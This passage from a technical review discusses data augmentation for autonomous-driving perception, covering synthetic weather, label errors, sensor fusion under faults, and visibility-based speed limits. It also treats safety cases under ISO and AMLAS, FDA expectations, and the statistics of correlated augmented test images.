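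Learned weather did much better in a comparison on traffic signs. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) used CURE-TSR, the data set from the mirroring example, which has snow and rain added at five severities. They trained a small classifier on 19,610 clear images together with altered copies, and averaged the results of five runs. One set of copies came from AugMix, and the others came from a generative network that had learned to add the weather being tested. The simplest method used the network to add one random version of the weather to each image. Another method, which took more computation, searched in ten steps for the version that most confused the classifier.

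In the heaviest rain, the classifier trained without augmentation was 57.9% accurate, and the one trained with AugMix was 29.7% accurate. Training with random learned rain gave 59.2% accuracy, and training with the search gave 62.8%. In the heaviest snow, AugMix reached about 55% and the learned methods about 76%.

AugMix also left the classifier badly overconfident in rain. The classifier got 30% of the signs right and had a calibration error of 54.6 percentage points, which implies an average confidence of about 84% if it was overconfident throughout. Confidence that high would not prompt a driving system that relied on it to slow down. The learned methods kept the calibration error between 20 and 22 points, which is still poor.

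This comparison puts AugMix at a disadvantage. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues ran it without its usual penalty for inconsistent predictions, and AugMix contains nothing resembling rain, whereas the generative network had learned from examples of it. The experiment shows the value of learning a known kind of weather, but not how either method performs in weather absent from training.

In the heaviest rain (severity 5), the search method reached 70.2% after training on rain of severity 2, compared with 62.8% after training at severity 5. In snow, training at the higher severity worked better at high severities. Developers should therefore tune the training severity separately for each kind of weather.

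### Weather added by image-editing models

Recent image-editing models can add weather from a written instruction, without a simulator or matched pairs. Gurbindo, Brando and colleagues (2025), in *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix*, gave a diffusion model instructions such as "Add dense fog to the image." They trained detectors either on clear daytime photographs alone or on an equally large set in which half the photographs had edited weather. The table shows mAP on real photographs for Faster R-CNN and a medium-sized YOLOv10.

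| Test condition | Faster R-CNN, clear only → with edits | YOLOv10, clear only → with edits |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.429 → 0.449 | 0.255 → 0.256 |
| Night | 0.345 → 0.413 | 0.182 → 0.169 |
| Rain | 0.348 → 0.375 | 0.192 → 0.182 |
| Snow | 0.413 → 0.435 | 0.224 → 0.215 |
| Clear day | 0.635 → 0.728 | 0.375 → 0.372 |

Faster R-CNN improved in all conditions, but most on clear days, even though the method was meant to prepare it for bad weather. The edits may simply have made the training data more varied, or one training run may have turned out better than the other by chance. The published margins of error come from resampling the test images, so they do not cover differences between training runs.

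YOLOv10 gained nothing overall, and its scores for pedestrians fell in all four difficult conditions. Its average precision for pedestrians dropped from 0.222 to 0.173 at night and from 0.151 to 0.102 in rain. In a parallel experiment with simulated test images, both detectors gained 0.10 mAP or more in fog and at night. A developer who tested only in the simulator would have expected an improvement that most of these real-road results do not show.

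### Wrong labels in generated weather

Adding fog with a formula doesn't move any objects, so the original bounding boxes still fit. An image-editing model redraws the whole picture and may change what is in it, for example by turning a red light green. If it removes a pedestrian, the old box trains the detector to report people who aren't there. If it adds a pedestrian, the new figure has no box, and the detector learns to treat a visible person as background.

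Gurbindo and colleagues checked their edited images by hand and discarded those with missing objects or extreme changes. Of the 4,247 images edited for each condition, they kept 4,137 for night, 3,799 for snow, 3,449 for rain and 2,981 for fog, a loss of about 30% for fog.

Newer editing models produce more convincing weather, which makes their other mistakes easier to overlook. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) tested four editing models and two ordinary augmentation libraries by using them to add fog, rain, snow and darkness to 40 clear driving photographs. Three AI models compared each result with its original and accepted it only if the weather looked convincing and the rest of the scene was unchanged.

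The judges accepted 94.8% of the results from the best editing model, Qwen, but only 26.3% from the better library. The libraries came close only on fog, where the judges accepted more than 60% of their results. Of the better library's rejected results, 97.5% were rejected solely because they looked unrealistic. Altered scene content was the sole reason for 66.7% of Qwen's rejections and 74.0% of those for OpenAI's editing model.

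Those percentages are shares of the rejections. OpenAI's model had an acceptance rate of 85.8%, so changed content was the only fault found in roughly one judgement in ten. For Qwen the figure is about one in thirty. The true rate of wrong labels could be higher or lower, because Ruck and colleagues did not have people check the verdicts and the judges disagreed. The strictest judge accepted 43.8% of the synthetic images, while the other two accepted over 70%.

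Image generators preserve some labels more reliably than others. Noguchi (2026) points out in *AtteConDA* that earlier generators worked from a map of which class fills each region, which keeps a car in the right place but doesn't fix the shape of a lane marking or the text on a sign. Users of one such generator reported missing lane markers, distorted vehicles and unreadable signs. In addition to this map, Noguchi's generator follows the distances and edges in the original photograph. It preserved objects and edges better than an earlier method but matched the class regions less well, so a trade-off remained despite the added constraints.

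Developers can limit the damage by leaving difficult regions mostly unchanged. Shapiro and colleagues blended each diffusion image with the simulator picture it came from, and gave the diffusion version little weight around cyclists because the model drew them badly. Developers can also run a strong detector on the original and edited images and send every disagreement to a human reviewer. This finds objects that the edit added or removed, but in thick fog it also flags objects that are merely hard to see. The reviewer then has to decide whether to keep their bounding boxes, remove them or exclude the region from training.

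### Detection scores and actual driving

Correct labels and a higher mAP do not guarantee better driving. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) applied 72 kinds of sensor disturbance to recorded data, then fed many of them into the live sensors of a Volkswagen Passat. The car drove at 20 km/h along a narrow street with parked vehicles. One driving system steered directly from camera images, and another planned a path around obstacles found by lidar.

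Results on recorded data predicted the car's driving poorly. On those data, simulated raindrops changed the steering predictions eight times as much, on average, as a filter that sharpens fine detail. But the car completed the route with the strongest raindrops, while with the strongest filter setting it had a collision failure 96% of the way along. With lidar, thinning out the points lost about a quarter of the detections but caused no driving failures. Small random shifts in the points lost only about 6% of the detections, but one run failed after a tenth of the route.

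The timing of missed detections probably explains part of this. Lambertenghi and colleagues saw parked vehicles disappear from the lidar system's output for a few frames and then return, which may have kept the planner from settling on a path. Such gaps barely change an average over frames, so developers should measure the longest run of consecutive misses for each object as well as the share of frames in which the detector finds it.

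They also retrained the steering network on disturbed images and used it to drive in real conditions, including rain, sun glare and mud on the windscreen. They report that it became more robust without getting worse in good conditions. This is more direct evidence than a score on synthetic weather, but it comes from one street and three runs per condition.

### Recognising a degraded camera

However it was trained, a driving system has to detect when visibility is too poor for it. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has been investigating Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility since October 2024. The investigation began with four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, and has since grown to cover nine crashes, one of them fatal, and about 3.2 million vehicles.

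The agency is investigating whether the system detects when its cameras are degraded and warns the driver in time. An investigation does not establish a defect, and this one concerns monitoring and warnings, so the crashes are not evidence for or against any choice of augmentation.

Augmentation can make monitoring harder. A detector trained to give the same answer with and without fog may also give much the same confidence, so its output reveals little about the fog. The system needs a separate monitor, trained to respond to the changes that the detector learns to ignore. The augmentation program can supply the training data, because it controls how much fog, blur or glare is added to each image. The baseline network's weak results on DRIVE-C's sensor-health scores suggest that such monitors need more work.

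In fog, a system can also estimate the attenuation by comparing objects that should look alike. Suppose the lane markings 40 m ahead have 41% of the contrast of those 10 m ahead. The fog model gives $e^{-30\beta} = 0.41$, so $\beta$ is about 0.03 and the visibility about 100 m. Worn paint or a patch of shade would distort a single reading, so the system should combine many readings.

### Training sensor fusion on simulated faults

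A second sensor can help if the system can identify which sensor is more reliable. In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a driving network on simulated camera and lidar faults. Their program produces eight kinds of camera fault, including glare, mud on the lens and motion blur, and five kinds of lidar fault. It also supplies a mask $M$ for each damaged image, with values from 0 for an untouched pixel to 1 for a destroyed one.

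The mask teaches the network to estimate its own unreliability at every point. If $V_{\text{clean}}$ is the estimate for the undamaged image, the target for the damaged one is

$$V_{\text{target}} = V_{\text{clean}}\,e^{\alpha M}.$$

With $\alpha = 3$, the value used for most of the outputs, the target for a destroyed pixel is about 20 times the clean value. The network then gives less weight to unreliable areas within each sensor's data, and shifts weight from the worse sensor to the better one. If mud covers one corner of the lens, the network can still use the rest of the image.

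Tao and colleagues tested it on 36 routes in CARLA, with faults lasting the whole route. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each collision or traffic offence. TransFuser is an established network that combines the two sensors without estimating their reliability.

| Damaged sensor | TransFuser | Fusion trained on faults |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 32.1 | 42.6 |
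| Lidar | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | 24.5 | 38.2 |

The new network did best in all three cases but was still far from safe. With a damaged camera, it completed 91% of the route on average, but its offences cut its score roughly in half. Most of the test faults were also of kinds seen in training, although they occurred on unseen routes and were sometimes more severe. One of these faults, a shift in colour, raised the network's estimate of unreliability by only a tenth, which could matter for a system that reads traffic lights.

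The network also outputs an uncertainty estimate for its planned path, and this estimate rises when damage is severe. A separate controller could use the estimate to slow the car.

Combining a camera with lidar helps less in fog, because fog weakens both sensors. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so at an attenuation of 0.03 per metre, only 5% of the usual signal returns from an object 50 m away, and 0.25% from one at 100 m. Droplets near the sensor also reflect light and create false points. Radar passes through fog much better but gives a coarser picture. Developers should simulate the same fog in every sensor at once, since training on one fault at a time would teach the network to rely on always having one clean sensor.

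### Slowing down and handing over

Once the system knows how far it can see, it can limit its speed so that the car can stop within that distance. If $r$ is the range at which it reliably detects a pedestrian, $\tau$ its reaction time and $a$ its braking deceleration, the speed $v$ has to satisfy

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le r.$$

With a reaction time of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 5 m/s² on a wet road, a car that detects obstacles at 50 m can stop in time from 72 km/h, or from 49 km/h if it detects them at 25 m. If augmentation extends the detection range from 50 m to 60 m in the same fog, the car could drive at about 80 km/h, but it would then have no more stopping margin than before. The developer has to decide in advance whether to use the gain for speed or for safety.

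Handing over to the driver takes longer than braking. If a driver needs 5 s to look up, understand the situation and take control, a car at 72 km/h travels 100 m in that time, twice the distance at which its detector can find a pedestrian. The car therefore has to warn the driver while visibility is still falling, and it should slow down without waiting for a response.

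## What augmentation contributes to a safety case

A car can match its speed to its detection range only if the developer knows that range and can justify the figure to others. That justification belongs in a safety case. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable for a particular use and setting. Augmentation can support parts of that argument, mainly those about training.

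### Claims, evidence and objections

A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "the car brakes in time for pedestrians at night", and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. For a perception component, the developer has to show that:

- meeting the component's requirements would keep the risk of the whole system acceptable
- the training and test data suit the operational design domain
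- the component meets its requirements on data that played no part in its development
- the system notices when conditions go beyond those tested, and responds safely.

Augmentation bears mostly on the second claim. The third needs test results, which a developer can't infer from the training method. An assessor still has reason to examine the training, because no test covers every situation. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), which sets out a widely cited method for building safety arguments, therefore requires evidence about the data and the development process as well as test results.

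Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues build on a newer method, Assurance 2.0, which also records defeaters, meaning reasons why a claim might be false. The developer has to answer each one or accept it openly as a remaining risk. One defeater for a night-time detector is that the darkened training images kept boxes around pedestrians who were no longer visible, so the detector learned to guess. The developer could answer this defeater by having people review those images, but not by reporting how many there are.

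### Three standards for road vehicles

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) divides the subject among three documents.

| Document | Risk it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in hardware or software | A memory error corrupts the camera image |
| ISO 21448 | Insufficient performance without a fault | The camera works, but the detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothing |
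| ISO/PAS 8800 | Both kinds of risk, where AI contributes to them | The detector misses the pedestrian because few training images showed people at night |

The third is ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), which adapts the other two to AI. It describes a life cycle for AI systems and their datasets but leaves the analysis of vehicle-level hazards to the older standards. Because uses of AI vary so much, it gives principles from which each developer builds an argument for a particular product, rather than detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable risk. It also has a clause on confidence in the software tools used to develop AI models. These tools include augmentation programs, in which a bug that warps an image and its labels differently can damage a whole training set.

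*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the gaps that safety standards left when BMW developed a system that drives itself in motorway traffic jams. ISO 26262 takes the specification as given, so if nobody specified that the car should slow down for potholes, failing to do so is not a fault. It also calls for developers to resolve every error they find, which is impossible for a perception component that will always miss a few pedestrians. ISO 21448 calls for developers to derive component targets from a vehicle-level risk target but is vague about how, and ISO/PAS 8800 takes the component targets as given.

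A component's augmentation should be documented even when ISO 26262 gives its hazards a low rating. The standard rates hazards by severity, exposure and controllability, and requires only ordinary quality management for the lowest-rated ones, so a safety case can overlook the components that cause them. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a perception component that mistakes an ordinary road for the nearby motorway and offers hands-off driving there. ISO 26262 assigns no safety level to this hazard because the driver remains responsible, but ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the remaining risk.

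### What the standards require of datasets

AMLAS sets four kinds of data requirement. Relevance means the data match the intended use, for example by coming from a camera mounted at the same height. Completeness means they cover the ways conditions vary. Accuracy concerns the labels, and balance concerns how examples are distributed across classes and conditions. AMLAS also requires separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification. The people who collect the verification data look for realistic ways to make the model fail. They hide these data from the developers, who could otherwise fix the particular examples without fixing the underlying weakness.

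The AMLAS guidance calls for augmentation when collecting enough real examples would be infeasible, dangerous or too expensive. The developer has to log what the augmentation program did and justify the claim that simulated conditions reflect reality well enough. For scans altered to imitate different patient positions, the guidance suggests that a clinician review a random sample. In another example, a chest X-ray classifier must handle rotations of up to 15°, so the developer rotates every X-ray in both directions in steps of 1°, giving 31 versions of each, including the original. The guidance lists augmentation as a step in generating data for all three sets, so its use is not confined to training.

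Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, summarise the dataset properties in ISO/PAS 8800 as accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Completeness includes covering plausible disturbances of the input, which augmentation can supply. Independence means that no information leaks between datasets. Information leaks if consecutive video frames are split between the training and test sets, or if a photograph is in one set and its darkened copy is in the other. Developers should therefore divide the original recordings between the sets before augmenting them.

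Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues treat augmented data as a separate category from physically collected and fully synthetic data. A 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 lists "Augmentation of data" among "Training safety measures" in an informative annex, which sets no requirements. A developer who cites the standard to support augmentation is therefore citing advice on training, which is a weaker basis than a requirement that the product has met.

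### Expectations for medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them. Its main document on what applications for AI devices should contain is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft that binds neither the agency nor manufacturers. *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still described it as a draft in May 2026. The draft has separate sections on risk assessment, data management, validation and monitoring after release. According to *FDA Would Like to Join You in the Sandbox* (Lenz and Baumhardt, 2025), both this draft and a final guidance on planned changes to AI devices recommend practices for managing the data used in development, tuning and testing.

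The draft also calls for evidence on whether a device benefits patients similarly across races, ethnicities, sexes and ages. Ordinary augmentation adds little to this evidence, because rotating and darkening scans of adults does not produce scans of children, and 31 rotated versions of one X-ray still come from one patient.

*Artificial Intelligence Program*, an archived FDA page, lists data augmentation and synthetic data for both training and testing as a research area, because patient datasets are often small and fragmented. This listing does not mean that the agency accepts synthetic test data as evidence. The draft encourages manufacturers to consult the agency early if they plan to use novel validation methods. A company that wants altered scans to count as test cases would be wise to consult the agency before running the test.

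### One requirement from hazard to evidence

This example traces a requirement for a road camera. Its numbers are invented, but each follows from the one before. The hazard is that a car travelling at 50 km/h on a dark street fails to brake for a pedestrian. The camera works but the detector misses the person, so the case falls under ISO 21448. ISO 26262 would apply if the cause were a fault, such as a broken camera cable.

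With a reaction time of 0.5 s and a braking deceleration of 5 m/s², the car needs 26 m to stop. The developer adds a margin and requires detection at a distance of at least 30 m.

The required detection rate comes from a risk target. Suppose the developer accepts one failure to brake per 10 million km of night driving, and the car has to brake for a pedestrian once every 10,000 km. That allows one failure in 1,000 encounters, or 0.1%. If radar finds 95% of the pedestrians that the camera misses, the camera may miss 2%. The camera detector must therefore find at least 98% of pedestrians by 30 m, counted per encounter rather than per frame. A limit on false alarms is also necessary, since a detector could meet the detection requirement by reporting pedestrians everywhere.

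The 95% for radar has to be measured in encounters where the camera failed, because conditions that make one sensor fail may make the other fail too. In an illustrative example from Werling and colleagues, three sensors vote and the car brakes if at least two detect the pedestrian. Of 1,000 pedestrians, the first sensor missed none, the second missed one and the third missed two. If their failures are independent, the whole system fails about once in 90,000 encounters. Showing that rate by testing the car as a whole would take roughly 100,000 encounters without a failure. But if rain at night made two sensors miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters, the true failure rate would be at least nine times the estimate.

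The developer then writes the dataset requirement, which specifies recordings from the production camera on lit and unlit streets, on wet and dry roads, with pedestrians of different sizes in light and dark clothing. Lidar recorded at the same time helps labellers place boxes around people who are hard to see. Suppose the developer can collect only a few thousand such encounters, mostly under street lights, and decides to fill the gap in the training set with darkened copies of images taken at dusk.

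In the camera's logs, pedestrians at night receive between 1/4 and 1/64 of the light they receive at dusk. In a labelling test, people find nearly every pedestrian in image copies darkened to 1/16, but miss more in darker copies. The developer therefore samples the darkening factor between 1/16 and 1.

Multiplying a dusk image's pixel values by one sixteenth does not reproduce the noise of a darker scene, because photons arrive at random. A pixel that collects 1,600 photons at dusk has random noise of about 40 photons, or 2.5%. At a sixteenth of the light, it collects 100 photons with noise of about 10, or 10%. Darkening the dusk image leaves the noise at 2.5%, so the program has to add the rest. It also has to add the motion blur from a longer exposure.

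The evidence then comes from real night recordings that the developers have not seen, made in cities that supplied no training data. The detector passes if it misses the pedestrian in at most 12 of 1,000 independent encounters. A detector with a true miss rate of 2% would pass less than 5% of the time. The developer also sets a limit for each important group, because if 100 of the pedestrians were children, the detector could miss 10 of them and still pass overall.

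The run-time monitor covers the remaining light levels, from a sixteenth to a sixty-fourth of the light at dusk. It estimates the light level from the camera's exposure settings and slows the car to 30 km/h, at which the car needs 11 m to stop. Detection at that shorter range needs a separate test. In the motorway example given by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, the system must similarly alert the driver and begin slowing down within 100 ms if its confidence that it is on a permitted road falls below 0.80.

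In this chain, augmentation is a means of meeting the requirement. The developer can drop darkened images from training if the detector passes the night test without them, but a good augmentation program does not make up for a failed test.

### Why augmented test images are not independent evidence

Suppose the company has 1,000 real night scenes for testing and makes 20 variants of each by changing the brightness, noise and blur. The detector finds the pedestrian in all 20,000 images. If these were independent tests and the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no failures would be $(1-p)^{20{,}000}$. The approximate 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%. For $n$ independent tests without a failure, it is about

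$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

which gives 0.015% here.

The tests are not independent, though. Variants of a scene share the same pedestrian, clothing, pose and background, so a detector that finds the person in one variant will probably find them in the others. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from one household, and they correct for it with an effective sample size. For $k$ scenes, $m$ variants of each and a correlation $\rho$ between the results for two variants of one scene, it is

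$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With a correlation of 0.9, the 20,000 images are equivalent to $20{,}000/18.1 \approx 1{,}105$ independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.27%, eighteen times as high as the naive figure. Even an unlimited number of variants would raise the effective sample size only to 1,111. The company would need 18,100 scenes with 20 variants each to support the claim of 0.015%.

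The correction is only approximate for rare failures, because it comes from a formula for the variance of an average, and detectors with the same failure rate and the same correlation can fail in different patterns. If each scene that causes failures does so in about 18 of its 20 variants, the bound of 0.27% is right. If instead 90% of scenes give the same result in every variant and the other 10% give unrelated results across variants, the correlation is still 0.9, but a test without failures gives a bound of about 0.10%.

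A test without failures also gives no information about how failures correlate, so the developer has to estimate $\rho$ from earlier models, which may have failed differently. Counting each scene once is simpler and more cautious, and gives a bound of 0.30%, but it still assumes that the scenes are independent. A thousand scenes from ten drives along the same streets amount to fewer than a thousand independent ones. In medicine, the unit to count is usually the patient.

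Besides the problem of correlation, the bound applies only to images like the ones tested. If the program's darkness differs from real darkness, testing 18,100 scenes would give a precise bound on the failure rate in simulated darkness, but not in real darkness. The real failure rate is likely to be higher than the test indicates when the same program also made the training images, as the work of Mintun and colleagues on benchmark corruptions suggests.

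### The dispute over coverage

Developers disagree about whether synthetic variation may count towards coverage, the share of the operating conditions that the data include. One reason to count it is that a company is unlikely to photograph every combination of conditions. AMLAS gives the example of a system that recognises 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of occlusion, which makes 16,856 combinations. Another reason is that some scenes, such as a child running in front of a fast car, are too dangerous to stage.

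Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues give a worked example in which engineers suspect that shadows will confuse a camera system, so they generate scenes with hazardous shadows and add them to the test set. The researchers describe the result as objective evidence that the system meets its safety requirements under extreme conditions.

AMLAS is more cautious, treating every simulation as a simplification and requiring the developer to identify the gaps between simulation and reality and show that they don't matter for safety. In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) accept simulation as a way to study hazardous situations safely but consider real-world validation indispensable. The image-editing experiment by Gurbindo and colleagues supports this caution, since both detectors improved in simulated fog and darkness but only one improved on real photographs.

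The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. If a detector reports a shadow as an obstacle in even one realistic, correctly labelled synthetic image, the developer has found a weakness to investigate. Passing a synthetic test is much weaker evidence, because it supports a claim about real roads only as far as the images resemble them. Developers can therefore use synthetic scenes to search for failures, but should not use them to calculate a failure rate unless they have measured the gap between synthetic and real images.

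The size of that gap depends on the transformation. Rotating an X-ray by 5° closely reproduces what happens when a patient lies at a slight angle. Generated shadows, rain or darkness rest on many more assumptions. When a developer has both real and synthetic images of a condition, they can compare results on the two. If a detector finds 97% of pedestrians in synthetic rain at night but 91% in real rain at night, its scores for conditions with only synthetic images are probably too high as well.

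A fair coverage report would therefore give the number of combinations with real examples, the number with only synthetic ones, and the number with none. Even the first number is weak evidence about failure rates. To show that a sign recogniser errs on less than 2% of images in each of the 16,856 combinations, a developer would need about 150 independent images per combination, all classified correctly, or about 2.5 million in total. AMLAS accepts that full coverage is usually impossible and requires the developer to explain why the missing combinations are tolerable.

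### Records for an assessor

An assessor who sees only a list of transformations and a final score can't tell whether the augmentation was sound. The following records would let the assessor check.

| Record | What it should contain | Cause for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Transformations and ranges | Type, limits, probability, order and software version | A library's default settings |
| Justification of each range | Sensor logs, physical measurements and human labelling tests | "The images look realistic" |
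| Label checks | Random samples at every strength, and how many a reviewer rejected | A review of mild examples only |
| Origin of every image | The source recording or patient, and the dataset it belongs to | Copies of one recording in both training and test sets |
| Results by class and condition | Misses, false alarms and the number of independent scenes or patients | Averages, or counts of variants |
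| Comparison without augmentation | The same model, trained several times each way | A safety-relevant class that got worse |
| Held-out real data | Places, dates, sensors, who had access and how often they used it | Developers who adjusted the model after seeing the results |
| Changes since the test | Every retraining and the tests repeated afterwards | Old results for a new model |

Software can help check where images came from. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues describe a method that searches for leaks by computing a short code for each image, with similar images getting similar codes. The search may miss a mirrored or heavily warped copy, so it can't replace a record of each image's source. They also report that some datasets for online mapping include the same places in training and testing, and that scores fell significantly once researchers separated the places.

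The date of each record also matters. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues note that developers sometimes write a safety argument to document decisions they have already made. If the justification for a darkness range is dated after the final test, the developer may have chosen the range because it gave a good score.

Changing an augmentation range later requires retraining the model, which alters weights throughout it. Ullrich and colleagues point out that even fine-tuning makes earlier proofs and validations obsolete. According to Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 requires fresh approval before a modified AI system returns to use. A developer who widens the darkness range after a field complaint therefore has to repeat the daytime tests too, because retraining may have changed how the detector handles a pedestrian in full sun.
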